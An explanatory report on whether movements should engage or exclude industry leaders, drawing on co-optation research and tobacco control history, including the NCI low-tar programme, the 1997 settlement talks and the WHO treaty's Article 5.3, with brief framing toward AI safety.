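# Engaging or Excluding Industry Leaders: What Tobacco Control, Climate and Nuclear Disarmament Movements Learned, and What It Means for AI Safety

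## What does it mean for a movement to engage or exclude an industry's leaders?

Social movements that oppose what an industry does have to decide how to treat the people who run it. For example, a pesticide manufacturer's chief executive might ask to speak at the annual conference of a group that campaigns against the pesticide. If the group agrees, it may learn something or even change the executive's mind, but it also gives the company a platform. Campaigners against tobacco, fossil fuels and nuclear weapons have all faced similar choices. So has the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and advocates who worry about severe harm from advanced AI. One example is the dispute over Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, speaking at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, where many in the community meet.

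Engagement is any contact with an industry's leaders that aims to change what they do. Exclusion means refusing some form of contact, though few movements refuse every form.

### Forms of contact

The table runs roughly from contact that leaves a movement's own affairs alone to contact that reaches deep into them.

| Form | What happens |
|---|---|
| Public debate | A campaigner and an executive argue on neutral ground, such as a television studio |
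| Hosting | The movement gives the executive a place at its own event or venue |
| Private dialogue | The two sides meet without an audience, often on a promise of confidentiality |
| Joint programme | They run something together, such as a research project or a safety standard |
| Funding | The company or its leaders pay for part of the movement's work |
| Employment | The company hires people from the movement, or the reverse |
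| A seat where decisions are made | An executive joins the movement's board, or a campaigner joins a company body |

The order is only approximate, because the forms carry different kinds of risk. Hosting is public, so its main risk is legitimacy transfer, the standing a company gains with outsiders who see it alongside its critics. A private meeting gives the company little legitimacy unless it advertises the meeting, but outsiders cannot check what the campaigners conceded. A confidential briefing can also restrict what a campaigner can say more than a conference panel would, since the campaigner now knows things they cannot repeat. Money creates dependence even when nobody else knows about it, and dependence leads to conformity pressure, the pull to hold, or at least to voice, views that the other side will accept.

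A movement can therefore accept one form of engagement and refuse another without contradicting itself. Greenpeace refuses donations from companies but negotiates with them. A conference might let an executive take hostile questions but refuse to offer them a keynote or accept their company's sponsorship.

### Co-optation

Most refusals to engage industry leaders stem from a fear of co-optation. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the word its technical sense in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up to build dams and develop a poor farming region. In his account, an organisation co-opts new people when it brings them into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival. According to the reference entry *co-optation*, organisations usually choose these people for their elite status, specialist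 knowledge, or power to threaten the organisation's essential goals.

Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible position, which makes it look legitimate or spreads the administrative work, but keeps the real decisions for itself. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives actual influence, usually without announcing it, to outsiders strong enough to hurt it. The TVA let the agricultural colleges, and through them the main lobby of better-off farmers, shape its farm programme, and got local political protection in return. Selznick argued that in exchange for this protection, the TVA also opposed other New Deal agencies that its new allies disliked and retreated from some of its plans for public land.

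Later scholars have developed different parts of this account. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) stresses how leaders invite others to share power while maintaining their own and signalling legitimacy. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an analysis of five years of performance data from 500 organisations, supports the less familiar part, that an organisation's outside partners can tilt its work towards its more advantaged clients. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early development, reads that case differently and puts far more emphasis on open conflict and domination.

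The danger depends on who invites whom. When a company puts a critic on its advisory panel, the company is in the TVA's position, and the critic risks ending up like the farmers' associations, with a title and no power. When a movement invites a powerful executive, the movement is in the TVA's position, and the danger is of the informal kind, in which it starts to trim its programme to keep the executive involved.

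Scholars of social movements mostly use "co-optation" to mean absorbing critics, or giving them recognition, in a way that blunts their demands without meeting them. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson write that co-opted critics no longer look credible or independent, so they lose their legitimacy and political relevance. But Holdo and Bengtsson also question whether the powerful should always want this. An institution that hopes to gain legitimacy from an outside critic does better if the critic stays visibly independent, since a tame critic's approval carries little weight. Their examples come from movements and state institutions, but the same logic applies readily to companies. This is only partly reassuring, since a critic may stay fully independent through years of contact precisely because the company finds that independence useful.

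Co-optation can also happen gradually, without any single step looking like surrender. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, Coy and Hedeen studied the American community mediation movement over a quarter century of growing involvement with the court system, and divided the process into four stages with several steps in each.

Persuasion, compromise and regulatory capture can all look like co-optation. If new residue tests convince the campaigners in the pesticide example that the chemical is safer than they thought, and they soften their demands for that reason, the company has persuaded them. If they asked for a total ban and knowingly settle for a ban near schools, they have compromised, and they can say what they got. If they receive seats on the company's advisory council and stop calling for a ban, while the spraying goes on as before, the company has co-opted them. Regulatory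 capture happens to a public agency that comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.

Outsiders can find it nearly impossible to tell persuasion from co-optation, because in both cases a critic spends time with a company and then criticises it less. The difference is whether the company's arguments would have convinced the critic without a seat in its discussions, and even the critic may not know. An activist who says that a former ally "got co-opted" is also accusing the ally, not only describing what happened. *The Inner Struggle* (2025), an article on moral authenticity in movements, argues that moral concepts and judgements of responsibility are inherent in how activists experience co-optation.

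### Acceptance without advantages

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson classified the outcomes of 53 American challenging groups active between 1800 and 1945. He considered whether each group's antagonists came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

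| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

An invitation to the manufacturer's headquarters is a sign of acceptance, and a safer pesticide is a new advantage. A group that gets only the invitation has been co-opted. In the opposite case, pre-emption, the opponent makes concessions without recognising the group that demanded them. Something close to this happened to the Townsend Movement, which began in 1934 and, according to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, wanted $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over. It never got that plan, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935.

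Gamson makes little use of his famous fourfold table in his own book. The political scientist Marco Giugni, reviewing the field in *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998), points out that the empirical chapters mostly treat acceptance and new advantages separately. So Gamson defined co-optation well but said much less about what leads to it. He did find that groups with a single issue, a centralised organisation and no factions did better. Disruptive tactics were associated with both acceptance and new advantages, so confrontation did not keep groups from being recognised, at least in this sample.

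Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalyzed the full dataset Gamson had published and found that groups were more successful when they did not seek to displace their antagonists. This factor mattered most, followed by the number of alliances a group had. The finding is relevant to movements against an industry. A pesticide manufacturer can agree to make a safer product, but it has nothing to agree to when campaigners want it gone. Those campaigners may still be right about what is needed, but they should expect less from talks.

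There are serious objections to the coding and the method, many of which Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, had gathered in an earlier working paper:

- The cases are not independent. One group's success may depend on another's fate, as when a radical group changes the prospects of moderate ones (the radical flank effect).
- Simple two-way tables cannot separate a group's own choices from outside events that helped or hurt it.
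- Trade unions make up a large share of the sample. For a union, recognition by the employer is a large part of the prize, which is hardly true of a group that wants a chemical off the market.
- The indicators are crude, and they do not distinguish objective success from success as participants saw it.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone went furthest, concluding in a 1980 reanalysis that organisation and tactics had no effect on success and that broad national crises mattered most. The debate that followed never fully settled the question. Gamson's definition of success also counts acceptance as success in its own right, so a group can succeed by that measure without winning anything for the people it speaks for.

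Whether that is a mistake depends on what acceptance leads to. Amenta and colleagues (1992), whose scheme Giugni describes, treat co-optation as one level of success, alongside policy gains and full membership of the political system. Rochon and Mazmanian (1993) argue that a group may win real gains more easily once it has some acceptance. On that view, a seat without results is sometimes an early stage. Groups can also lose advantages they have won. Piven and Cloward argued that American governments expanded welfare in times of unrest and usually withdrew the concessions once things calmed down. The same campaign can therefore fall into different categories at different dates, and anyone who calls it co-opted or victorious should specify the date they are judging.

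When a movement hosts an executive, it accepts the company as a legitimate party to the discussion. The sensible question is what advantage the movement received in return.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways that people with a tie to an organisation can respond when it goes wrong. They can exit, as when a customer stops buying, an employee resigns or an investor sells, or they can use voice, which means staying and arguing. A believable threat to leave gives an argument more force. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and they are often the ones who would have complained loudest. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to trucks.

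Equating engagement with voice and exclusion with exit works fairly well for shareholders and employees, but badly for protest groups. A group that never belonged to the company has nothing to leave, and it can use its voice forcefully while refusing every meeting. In the summer of 1995, Greenpeace called a boycott of Shell over the company's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Drivers, especially in Germany, avoided Shell's petrol stations, and within weeks Shell gave up the plan. Greenpeace used its voice without having any part in Shell's decision-making, and the exit came from the drivers.

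### Why the evidence is hard to read

Giugni uses Brent Spar, a seemingly clear case, to show how hard it is to prove that a movement caused anything. Sales fell, the company's image suffered and the company reversed its decision, but someone else, such as a politician, could have brought about the reversal. A movement's effect is even harder to prove when its contact with a company is friendly, because both sides choose whether to take part.

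Take some invented numbers. Ten companies agree to talk to campaigners, and six of them later change a harmful practice. Ten others refuse, and only two change. Talking looks as if it changed four companies. But suppose that five of the ten willing companies had planned the change already, which might be why they were happy to talk. Then the talks account for one company, and the other three in the gap are a selection effect, a difference between the groups that existed before the contact. In general:

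*observed gap = effect of contact + gap that would have existed anyway*

The second term can also be negative. If campaigners go to the worst companies first, useful talks will look useless.

The same problem affects judgements about critics. People who accept a company's invitations may have been moderate to begin with, so their mildness afterwards is weak evidence that the contact softened them. The sociologist Doug McAdam partly got round this problem in a study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that took mostly white northern students to Mississippi to help register Black voters. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes how McAdam found the applications of people who went and of people who were accepted but stayed at home, then interviewed members of both groups twenty years later. Those who went rated themselves as more radical straight after the summer, and the difference persisted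 for decades. Because everyone in the comparison had applied and been accepted, prior conviction explains less of the gap, though the people who dropped out may have been less committed from the start. A similar study of hosting would compare critics who attended a company's dinner with equally harsh critics who were invited but could not come.

Selection and real influence can occur together. Another study in the same chapter found that high school students who knew more about politics were more likely to join protests at college, and that the difference between protesters and others then grew. A researcher who compared the two groups only after college would have attributed the whole difference to protest.

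A cruder check is whether the change came before its supposed cause. Black voter turnout in the American South rose dramatically during the civil rights era, but three-quarters of the increase came before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which is a reason to doubt that those laws caused most of it. There is the same reason to doubt that a meeting changed a company's policy if the company made its decision before the meeting.

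Judging any case of contact or refusal requires knowing what the movement gained, what it gave up, and what would have happened otherwise. Participants can usually say what the movement gained, but they often have reasons not to look closely at what it gave up. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise, so the best available evidence is dates, internal company documents, and the conduct of similar companies that had no such contact. The same evidence is just as necessary for judging movements that shut executives out, since a victory that follows a boycott or a ban on contact may also have had other causes.

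## Why did tobacco control stop working with cigarette companies?

Evidence of that kind is unusually plentiful for tobacco, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. Before then, health authorities in the United States and Britain had cooperated with the companies for decades on research, warnings and cigarette design. Many tobacco control researchers and advocates now refuse even to share a panel with the companies.

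### The Frank Statement

In December 1953, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They chose to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, according to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded them that funding research would serve them better than shunning it, because their money could amplify the views of scientists who doubted the link.

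In January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. They wrote that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate with public health authorities and to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

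Some of the companies' own scientists took the evidence more seriously. PBS's *"Safer" Cigarettes* quotes a July 1958 memo in which a Philip Morris scientist wrote, "Evidence is building up that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer." The scientist suggested that the company admit the danger and use the admission against competitors who had no safer cigarette to sell. Philip Morris continued to deny the danger publicly for decades.

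The research committee did pay for real science. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* reports that it boasted of having supported the immunologist Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel-winning research. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes much of the industry's publicised research as "distracting" because it dealt with other causes of cancer and heart disease, even when it was technically sound. Holdo and Bengtsson's point that critics' approval is worth more when they stay independent applies to these grantees too. A respected immunologist who had never defended tobacco still made the council look like a serious scientific body.

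The companies chose some of the research projects themselves. In its later racketeering suit, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged that industry lawyers recommended which projects to approve and that six companies accepted their recommendations. The council's staff also spoke for the industry. In 1982 the council's scientific director, the pathologist Sheldon Sommers, told a House subcommittee that lung cancer "remains a biological mystery", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape*.

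Medical organisations also took industry money. The American Medical Association accepted $18 million in research funding from the industry and stayed nearly silent on smoking between 1964 and 1979, according to the Cancer History Project. The association may have had reasons other than the money to keep quiet.

### The search for a less hazardous cigarette

Government bodies also dealt with the industry, on varying terms. In 1962, Surgeon General Luther Terry set up an expert committee on smoking and invited the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, to nominate members alongside medical organisations and federal agencies. Only candidates who had taken no previous stand on tobacco were eligible, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The industry's limited role did not prevent the committee from concluding in 1964 that cigarettes cause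 lung cancer.

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, gave the companies a much larger role in the programme it ran from the late 1960s to develop a less hazardous cigarette. It was reasonable at the time to expect that a cigarette with less tar would do less harm, because animals exposed to more tar developed more tumours and people who smoked more cigarettes had more disease. The Public Health Service had endorsed this reasoning in 1966 (U.S. Surgeon General, 1981).

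NCI invited company representatives to join the Tobacco Working Group, which planned the research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of a parallel programme on tooth decay, gives NCI's reasons. The companies had product expertise that NCI lacked, and they would have to put any new design on the market. NCI also assumed that they wanted to promote safer cigarettes, and expected them to cooperate if it approached them positively. Most arguments for engaging an industry still take roughly this form.

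The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts* (2003) summarises the historian Mark Parascandola's analysis of how NCI's programme spent its money. The programme had spent more than $50 million on research by 1980, but only 3% went to other work on smoking and health, such as helping people quit or keeping them from starting. This may be the clearest drawback of working with the companies, which would have had little reason to help with research on how to stop people buying cigarettes.

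The premise then failed because of how people smoke. Manufacturers lowered tar readings mainly by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke (Hatsukami and Carroll, *Tobacco Harm Reduction*, 2020). The official test machine took standard puffs and left the holes open. In what researchers call compensation, smokers puffed harder, covered the holes with their lips or fingers, or smoked more cigarettes to get the amount of nicotine they wanted.

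In a hypothetical example, the machine records 14 milligrams of tar from an ordinary cigarette and 7 from a ventilated one. A smoker who blocks some of the holes and draws more deeply might still inhale 12 milligrams from the ventilated cigarette, about a seventh less than the ordinary one rather than the half shown on the label. Hatsukami and Carroll conclude that health risk did not fall in proportion to the machine readings, and that ventilated filters may even have raised rates of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, possibly because smokers inhaled more deeply.

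In *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1981), the Surgeon General concluded that no cigarette was safe. Tar and nicotine readings had fallen a long way by then, but the companies had been selling filters as "health protection" since the 1950s, before the National Cancer Institute (NCI) programme existed. NCI therefore cannot credit much of the drop to its influence over the companies.

Meanwhile, the companies had used the low readings to keep customers. One advertisement showed a smoker who had thought about quitting but switched to the low-tar brand True instead. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that manufacturers had known for decades that "light" and "low tar" cigarettes had no health benefit over ordinary ones. Her finding does not establish what each company scientist on the working group knew in, say, 1972. But NCI had invited the companies for their expertise, and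 they withheld what they knew about the most important question, whether low-tar cigarettes were less harmful.

NCI had also misjudged the companies' incentives. *Tobacco Company Efforts* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) traces how the industry's work on safer cigarettes faded, partly for technical reasons and partly because its lawyers feared liability. A company that advertised a safer cigarette would come close to admitting that its other cigarettes were dangerous, and plaintiffs could use that in court regardless of NCI's goodwill.

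Parascandola found that by 1977, public health critics were saying the programme did more for the tobacco industry than for public health. Its director, Gio Gori, continued to argue for less hazardous cigarettes, including in *Less Hazardous Smokes*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to the wiki SourceWatch, he later became an industry consultant. Gori had been making much the same argument at NCI, so his later career is only weak evidence that contact with the companies changed his views.

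### The 1997 settlement talks

The companies made their next major offer under legal pressure. Mississippi sued them in May 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers on public insurance, and by the end of 1997, 41 states had sued, according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998). Class actions were also growing, and whistleblowers had leaked damaging documents. The industry had always fought lawsuits aggressively, but in 1996 it began secret talks with several state attorneys general and plaintiffs' lawyers.

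When news of the talks broke that summer, tobacco control groups united in condemning them. The secret talks later resumed, and in April 1997 the public learned that Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was advising the attorneys general. Multinational Monitor reported that colleagues had begged Myers to stay out. His defenders replied that nobody could stop the talks, so someone should represent public health in them. According to Bloch and colleagues, most advocates thought it was simply wrong to negotiate secretly with the industry. Some predicted that outsiders would assume from Myers's presence that the whole movement approved, and Bloch and colleagues judge that this is what happened.

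On 20 June 1997 the negotiators announced a proposed national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, submit to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and restrict their advertising. In return, Congress would give them sweeping protection from lawsuits. Myers called it "the single-most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control in any nation".

Former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA Commissioner David Kessler led an advisory committee that judged the settlement far too weak. By February 1998 they were asking Congress for a law with "no deals and no trades". They wrote that the industry wanted "a measure of social respectability" as well as legal protection, which is close to what this report calls legitimacy transfer. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who had made thousands of industry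 documents public, led a more radical camp. Its members saw the deal as an industry ploy, wanted to bankrupt the companies, and trusted state and local campaigns more than the federal government, according to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001). When the dispute was at its worst, picketers outside Myers's office handed out "wanted" posters accusing him of selling out the public's health.

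Senator John McCain's bill, which reached the Senate floor in May 1998, strengthened the health measures and weakened the companies' legal protection. It would have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 a pack and penalised companies if youth smoking did not fall. The bill no longer shielded them from class actions, but it capped their liability at $6.5 billion a year. An amendment to remove even this protection survived an attempt to kill it, with support from senators who opposed immunity and others who hoped the amendment would sink the bill.

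As the price rose and the protection shrank, the companies stopped supporting the bill and spent $40 million on advertisements attacking it as a tax increase. Its supporters did not have the 60 votes needed to end debate, and the Republican leadership withdrew the bill on 17 June. Koop called this "public health malpractice".

In November 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four (Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota) had already settled for a total of about $36 billion.

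| | June 1997 proposal | Master Settlement Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Federal law, which Congress had to pass | Contract between companies and states |
| Payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | About $206 billion over 25 years |
| FDA regulation | Yes, with limits | None |
| Penalties if youth smoking stayed high | Yes | None |
| Marketing | Broad restrictions | Narrower: no billboards or cartoons, for example |
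| Protection from lawsuits | No class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct, a yearly cap on payouts | States gave up their own claims, but smokers could still sue |

The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes. Most states spent little of the money on reducing smoking.

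### A lost chance or a bad deal avoided?

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the movement had thrown away its best opportunity. His book *Smoke in Their Eyes* (Pertschuk, 2001) defends Myers and blames advocates who could not accept a compromise. It concedes that Myers made mistakes, above all by failing to keep important public health advocates informed, which left Glantz free to define the deal for everyone else. The book also quotes Jim Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine who advised on the states' suits, on advocates who "were addicted to the fight".

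The deal's opponents thought they had prevented a disaster. Litigation was just starting to work, and they feared that immunity would end it and set a precedent for other harmful industries. Bloch and colleagues point out that the separate state settlements gave the companies no liability protection, yet Minnesota won marketing restrictions and the disclosure of millions of documents. A critic interviewed by Multinational Monitor (1998) called the national deal "a one-shot blowout", whereas settling state by state let advocates learn from each agreement's loopholes.

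Neither account is neutral. Pertschuk was a friend of Myers. Bloch helped run the main coalition against immunity, and Daynard had represented plaintiffs against the companies.

Later events mostly support the opponents' position. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes without giving the companies immunity, so the chance to regulate had not been lost. But the delay lasted twelve years, while smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Nobody knows how many of those deaths earlier regulation would have prevented, and the FDA has struggled to use its powers. *Irreconcilable Conflict* (Novotny, 2013) describes how companies went to court to block the agency's graphic warning labels.

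It is also unclear whether the movement could have gotten the deal Pertschuk wanted. President Clinton declined to accept the June terms as written, and many Republicans opposed FDA regulation on principle. Bloch and colleagues regret the movement's divisions but concede that there may have been no good bill that Congress would have passed.

Myers negotiated with the companies and reached terms that a generation of advocates had failed to get. But the companies came to the talks because a growing number of states and private lawyers were suing them, and they left once the legal protection they were buying became too small. That looks like a business calculation, and it gives little reason to think that contact with Myers had changed their aims.

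### What the documents changed

Tobacco control's break with cigarette companies had begun by the late 1970s. American critics had turned against the NCI programme by 1977, and the historian Virginia Berridge finds that hostility to the industry was normal in British public health by the end of that decade. Gilmore and colleagues date the turn from partnership to exclusion to 1995, when researchers published the first studies of internal industry documents. That date only partly fits, because the documents cannot have caused a break that began more than fifteen years earlier.

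The industry's internal documents changed how people explained the failures of voluntary agreements. In 1972 the British government made a voluntary agreement with the industry under which packets carried "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". The companies regularly broke such agreements. Before the documents came out, an optimist could blame carelessness and ask for a better agreement. But a 1989 planning document, written for a major company in Britain, showed that companies knew the agreements were ineffective. The companies valued the agreements because they held off binding rules and gave the industry credibility and access to government. Other documents showed that companies ran youth smoking prevention programmes, often with governments as partners, to fight regulation.

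So contact with officials was itself part of what the companies wanted. Officials who thought that talking to the companies was at least better than not talking were giving them something they wanted and getting nothing in return.

A federal court backed this view in 2006. In a 1,682-page opinion, Judge Kessler found the major companies liable for civil racketeering and found that they had covered up the risks of smoking for decades, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts. The political arm of Myers's own organisation had joined the case against the companies.

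The documents were damaging because they showed that the companies privately knew about dangers they publicly denied. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because leaders of AI companies often warn publicly about their products' dangers. Kayser-Bril argues that these warnings are also a strategy, because talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms and from regulation. But Kayser-Bril infers this from public statements and their timing, which is much weaker evidence than the tobacco documents.

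Some researchers object that tobacco control has extended its distrust of the companies to any less harmful product they might sell. Hatsukami and Carroll report that many male smokers in Sweden switched to snus, a smokeless tobacco, and that rates of lung cancer and heart attacks fell along with smoking. Allan Erickson, formerly of the American Cancer Society, supports taking Philip Morris's money to promote such alternatives, according to The Cancer Letter's *Allan Erickson*. The low-tar episode is a good reason to demand independent tests of a company's claims, but it doesn't show whether a new product is safer.

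Setting conditions on contact with companies has not always worked. In January 2000 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, invited companies to submit evidence on reduced-risk products and told them in writing that the invitation was not an endorsement. Philip Morris sent a 772-page monograph on nicotine. It disclosed some of the company's funding, but Tan and colleagues found that it did not mention that company lawyers and managers had revised chapters.

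In 2013 the FDA invited Ruth Malone, the editor of the journal *Tobacco Control*, to join industry representatives on a panel about industry-funded research. Malone (2013) refused, citing the documents and Kessler's findings, and urged colleagues to do the same. Philip Morris executives had earlier used speaking engagements to claim falsely that they had "partnered" with leading health organisations, and she expected companies to use the panel in the same way. She offered to brief the FDA separately, and accepted that the agency might have to meet companies about proposed rules and compliance. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty already made a similar distinction in international law.

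## What does a formal rule of exclusion achieve, and what does it cost?

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control commits governments to measures such as tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws and advertising bans. It took effect in February 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). The United States signed it but never ratified it.

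Under Article 5.3, governments must shield their tobacco control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in ways that fit their national law. The clause does not mention meetings, money or seats on committees. An earlier draft would have required governments to avoid "harmful interference" by the industry. Gregory Jacob, a lawyer who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, writes in *Administering the Mark of Cain* (2018) that many delegations found this too strong, especially those whose constitutions guarantee open government and public participation.

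### What the guidelines permit

The parties agreed on detailed but non-binding guidelines in November 2008. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) sets out four principles:

1. The tobacco industry's interests and those of public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".
2. Governments that deal with the industry should be accountable and transparent.
3. Governments should require the industry to be accountable and transparent too.
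4. Governments should not give the industry incentives to set up or run its businesses, because its products are lethal.

Eight broad recommendations follow, divided into 34 specific ones. They treat the various forms of contact quite differently.

| Form of contact | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Meetings needed to regulate the industry | Hold them, in public where possible, and disclose the records |
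| Information from companies | Require it, and require it to be accurate |
| Partnerships and voluntary agreements | Refuse |
| Help with drafting tobacco laws | Refuse |
| Industry programmes to educate young people | Refuse to support them |
| Seats on bodies that set health policy | Refuse |
| Gifts or payments to officials | Forbid |
| Donations to parties and candidates | Forbid, or require full disclosure |

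Article 5.3 allows governments to deal with tobacco companies, but "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate them. For example, a health ministry that wants new warnings on cigarette packs may need to know how long manufacturers would take to change their printing. It can ask them at a public hearing, but it should not invite them to help write the rule. Nor should it accept a voluntary code in place of the rule, as Britain did in the early 1970s.

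Courts have also rejected the broader reading. In 2014 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation sued the government, partly over a private meeting between the finance minister and tobacco companies. Jacob reports that the court found no breach of the treaty, though the government restricted such contact after the case attracted publicity. An Indian court held that the guidelines did not bar officials from attending an industry-sponsored conference.

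The duty applies to governments and to people who help them make policy. A charity or scientific journal that refuses tobacco money does so by choice, even if it gives the same reasons.

### At the treaty's own conferences

The parties usually meet every two years. Organisations must apply to attend as observers. Since 2018 the conference has turned away any that have taken tobacco industry funding or have a vested interest in the industry, and any non-governmental organisation affiliated with it. Also in 2018, according to Corporate Accountability (2021), the parties began requiring observers, journalists and members of the public to declare any conflicts of interest with the industry.

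Ten organisations applied for observer status before the November 2025 conference in Geneva. According to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the conference's steering committee recommended admitting three, including the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, and rejecting seven. The document does not give the ground for each rejection. The seven did not necessarily have industry ties, because the committee could also reject a group for working in only one country or for having no tobacco control activities.

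These tests restrict national delegations much less, because each government picks its own. The guidelines ask governments not to appoint industry employees, and since 2018 each government has agreed to confirm, in a format of its choosing, that it has been mindful of this advice. A stricter proposal in 2016 would have barred delegates with ties even to state-owned tobacco companies. Several countries objected that Article 5.3 did not let anyone else choose their representatives.

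Companies barred from the conference can still lobby the governments that attend. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, a page from a monitoring project at the University of Bath, gives examples from 2025. Honduras met British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International beforehand to coordinate the country's position. Brazilian legislators and tobacco trade groups travelled to Geneva, where the organisers refused them entry to the conference, but they held several meetings there with Brazil's permanent representative to the United Nations.

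More than 1,600 people registered for the conference. Governments agreed on non-binding decisions about the industry's legal liability and environmental damage, but a proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed. Brazil and Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed competing texts on e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products, and after hours of debate the parties postponed the issue to 2027. Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies blamed the stalemate on unprecedented industry interference and called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control", as Sassmannshausen (2025) reports in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*. The stalemate alone doesn't prove interference, since governments also disagree about e-cigarettes for reasons of their own.

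### How far governments apply the rule

In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) checked how 155 countries had applied 24 of the 34 specific recommendations. They combined the countries' reports to the treaty secretariat with laws, codes of conduct and other records, and gave a country one point for each recommendation it had at least partly acted on.

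On average, countries had acted on only 16% of the recommendations, or just under four of the 24. Although 128 countries had at least one relevant measure, only eight had more than half. Official figures can therefore mislead. WHO reported in 2015 that over two-thirds of reporting countries had taken steps against industry interference, which was true if a single step counted.

Most of the measures also predated the treaty or applied beyond tobacco. A country scored points for general laws on officials' conflicts of interest or on political donations, which it might have passed for reasons unrelated to tobacco. The rules that countries wrote because of the treaty usually covered only the health ministry and rarely mentioned third parties who lobby for the industry.

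The study may understate how much governments do, because some countries reported poorly, informal practices leave few documents, and the researchers' emails to 104 governments brought only 15 replies. It may also overstate it, because the scoring gives a point for partial action, which makes a weak measure look as good as a strong one.

A set of papers in the journal *Tobacco Control* used interviews with officials and campaigners to investigate why so few governments went further. *Advancing whole-of-government approaches to tobacco control* (Barry, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022) used 131 interviews from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Uganda. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) used 115 from Ethiopia, India and Uganda. The papers come from the same project and share many interviews, so their findings don't independently confirm each other.

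Part of the problem was that many officials outside the health ministries barely knew the rule existed. Others knew that tobacco companies' interests conflicted with public health but still did not think they should avoid the companies. A Ugandan trade official accepted that there was a conflict of interest, "but you have to support the economy". An official at Ethiopia's customs authority told the interviewers that "talking to someone is not interference".

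Other laws and government practices also conflict with excluding the industry. One official said that Ugandan ministries must consult everyone a policy affects before it goes to the cabinet. Indian law requires large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social projects, while the guidelines ask governments to discourage tobacco companies from advertising such projects as good works. Officials often had no instructions on what counted as a "necessary" meeting. Where India had provided some guidance, one state health official found it useful for telling companies that "interaction does not imply partnership".

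Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues also question whether special rules for tobacco are the best approach. A code that applies only to health officials may reinforce the belief that tobacco is the health ministry's problem. General rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest might cover more of the officials whom companies approach.

### Rankings and interviews

In the most recent broad assessment, STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), civil society groups rated 100 countries. Of the 90 that updated their reports, 46 got worse and 34 improved, according to the full index. Brunei ranked best and the Dominican Republic worst. At least 20 governments had worked with the industry against smuggling, and legislators in 14 countries had promoted its interests. Peru became the ninth country to write Article 5.3 into its tobacco law.

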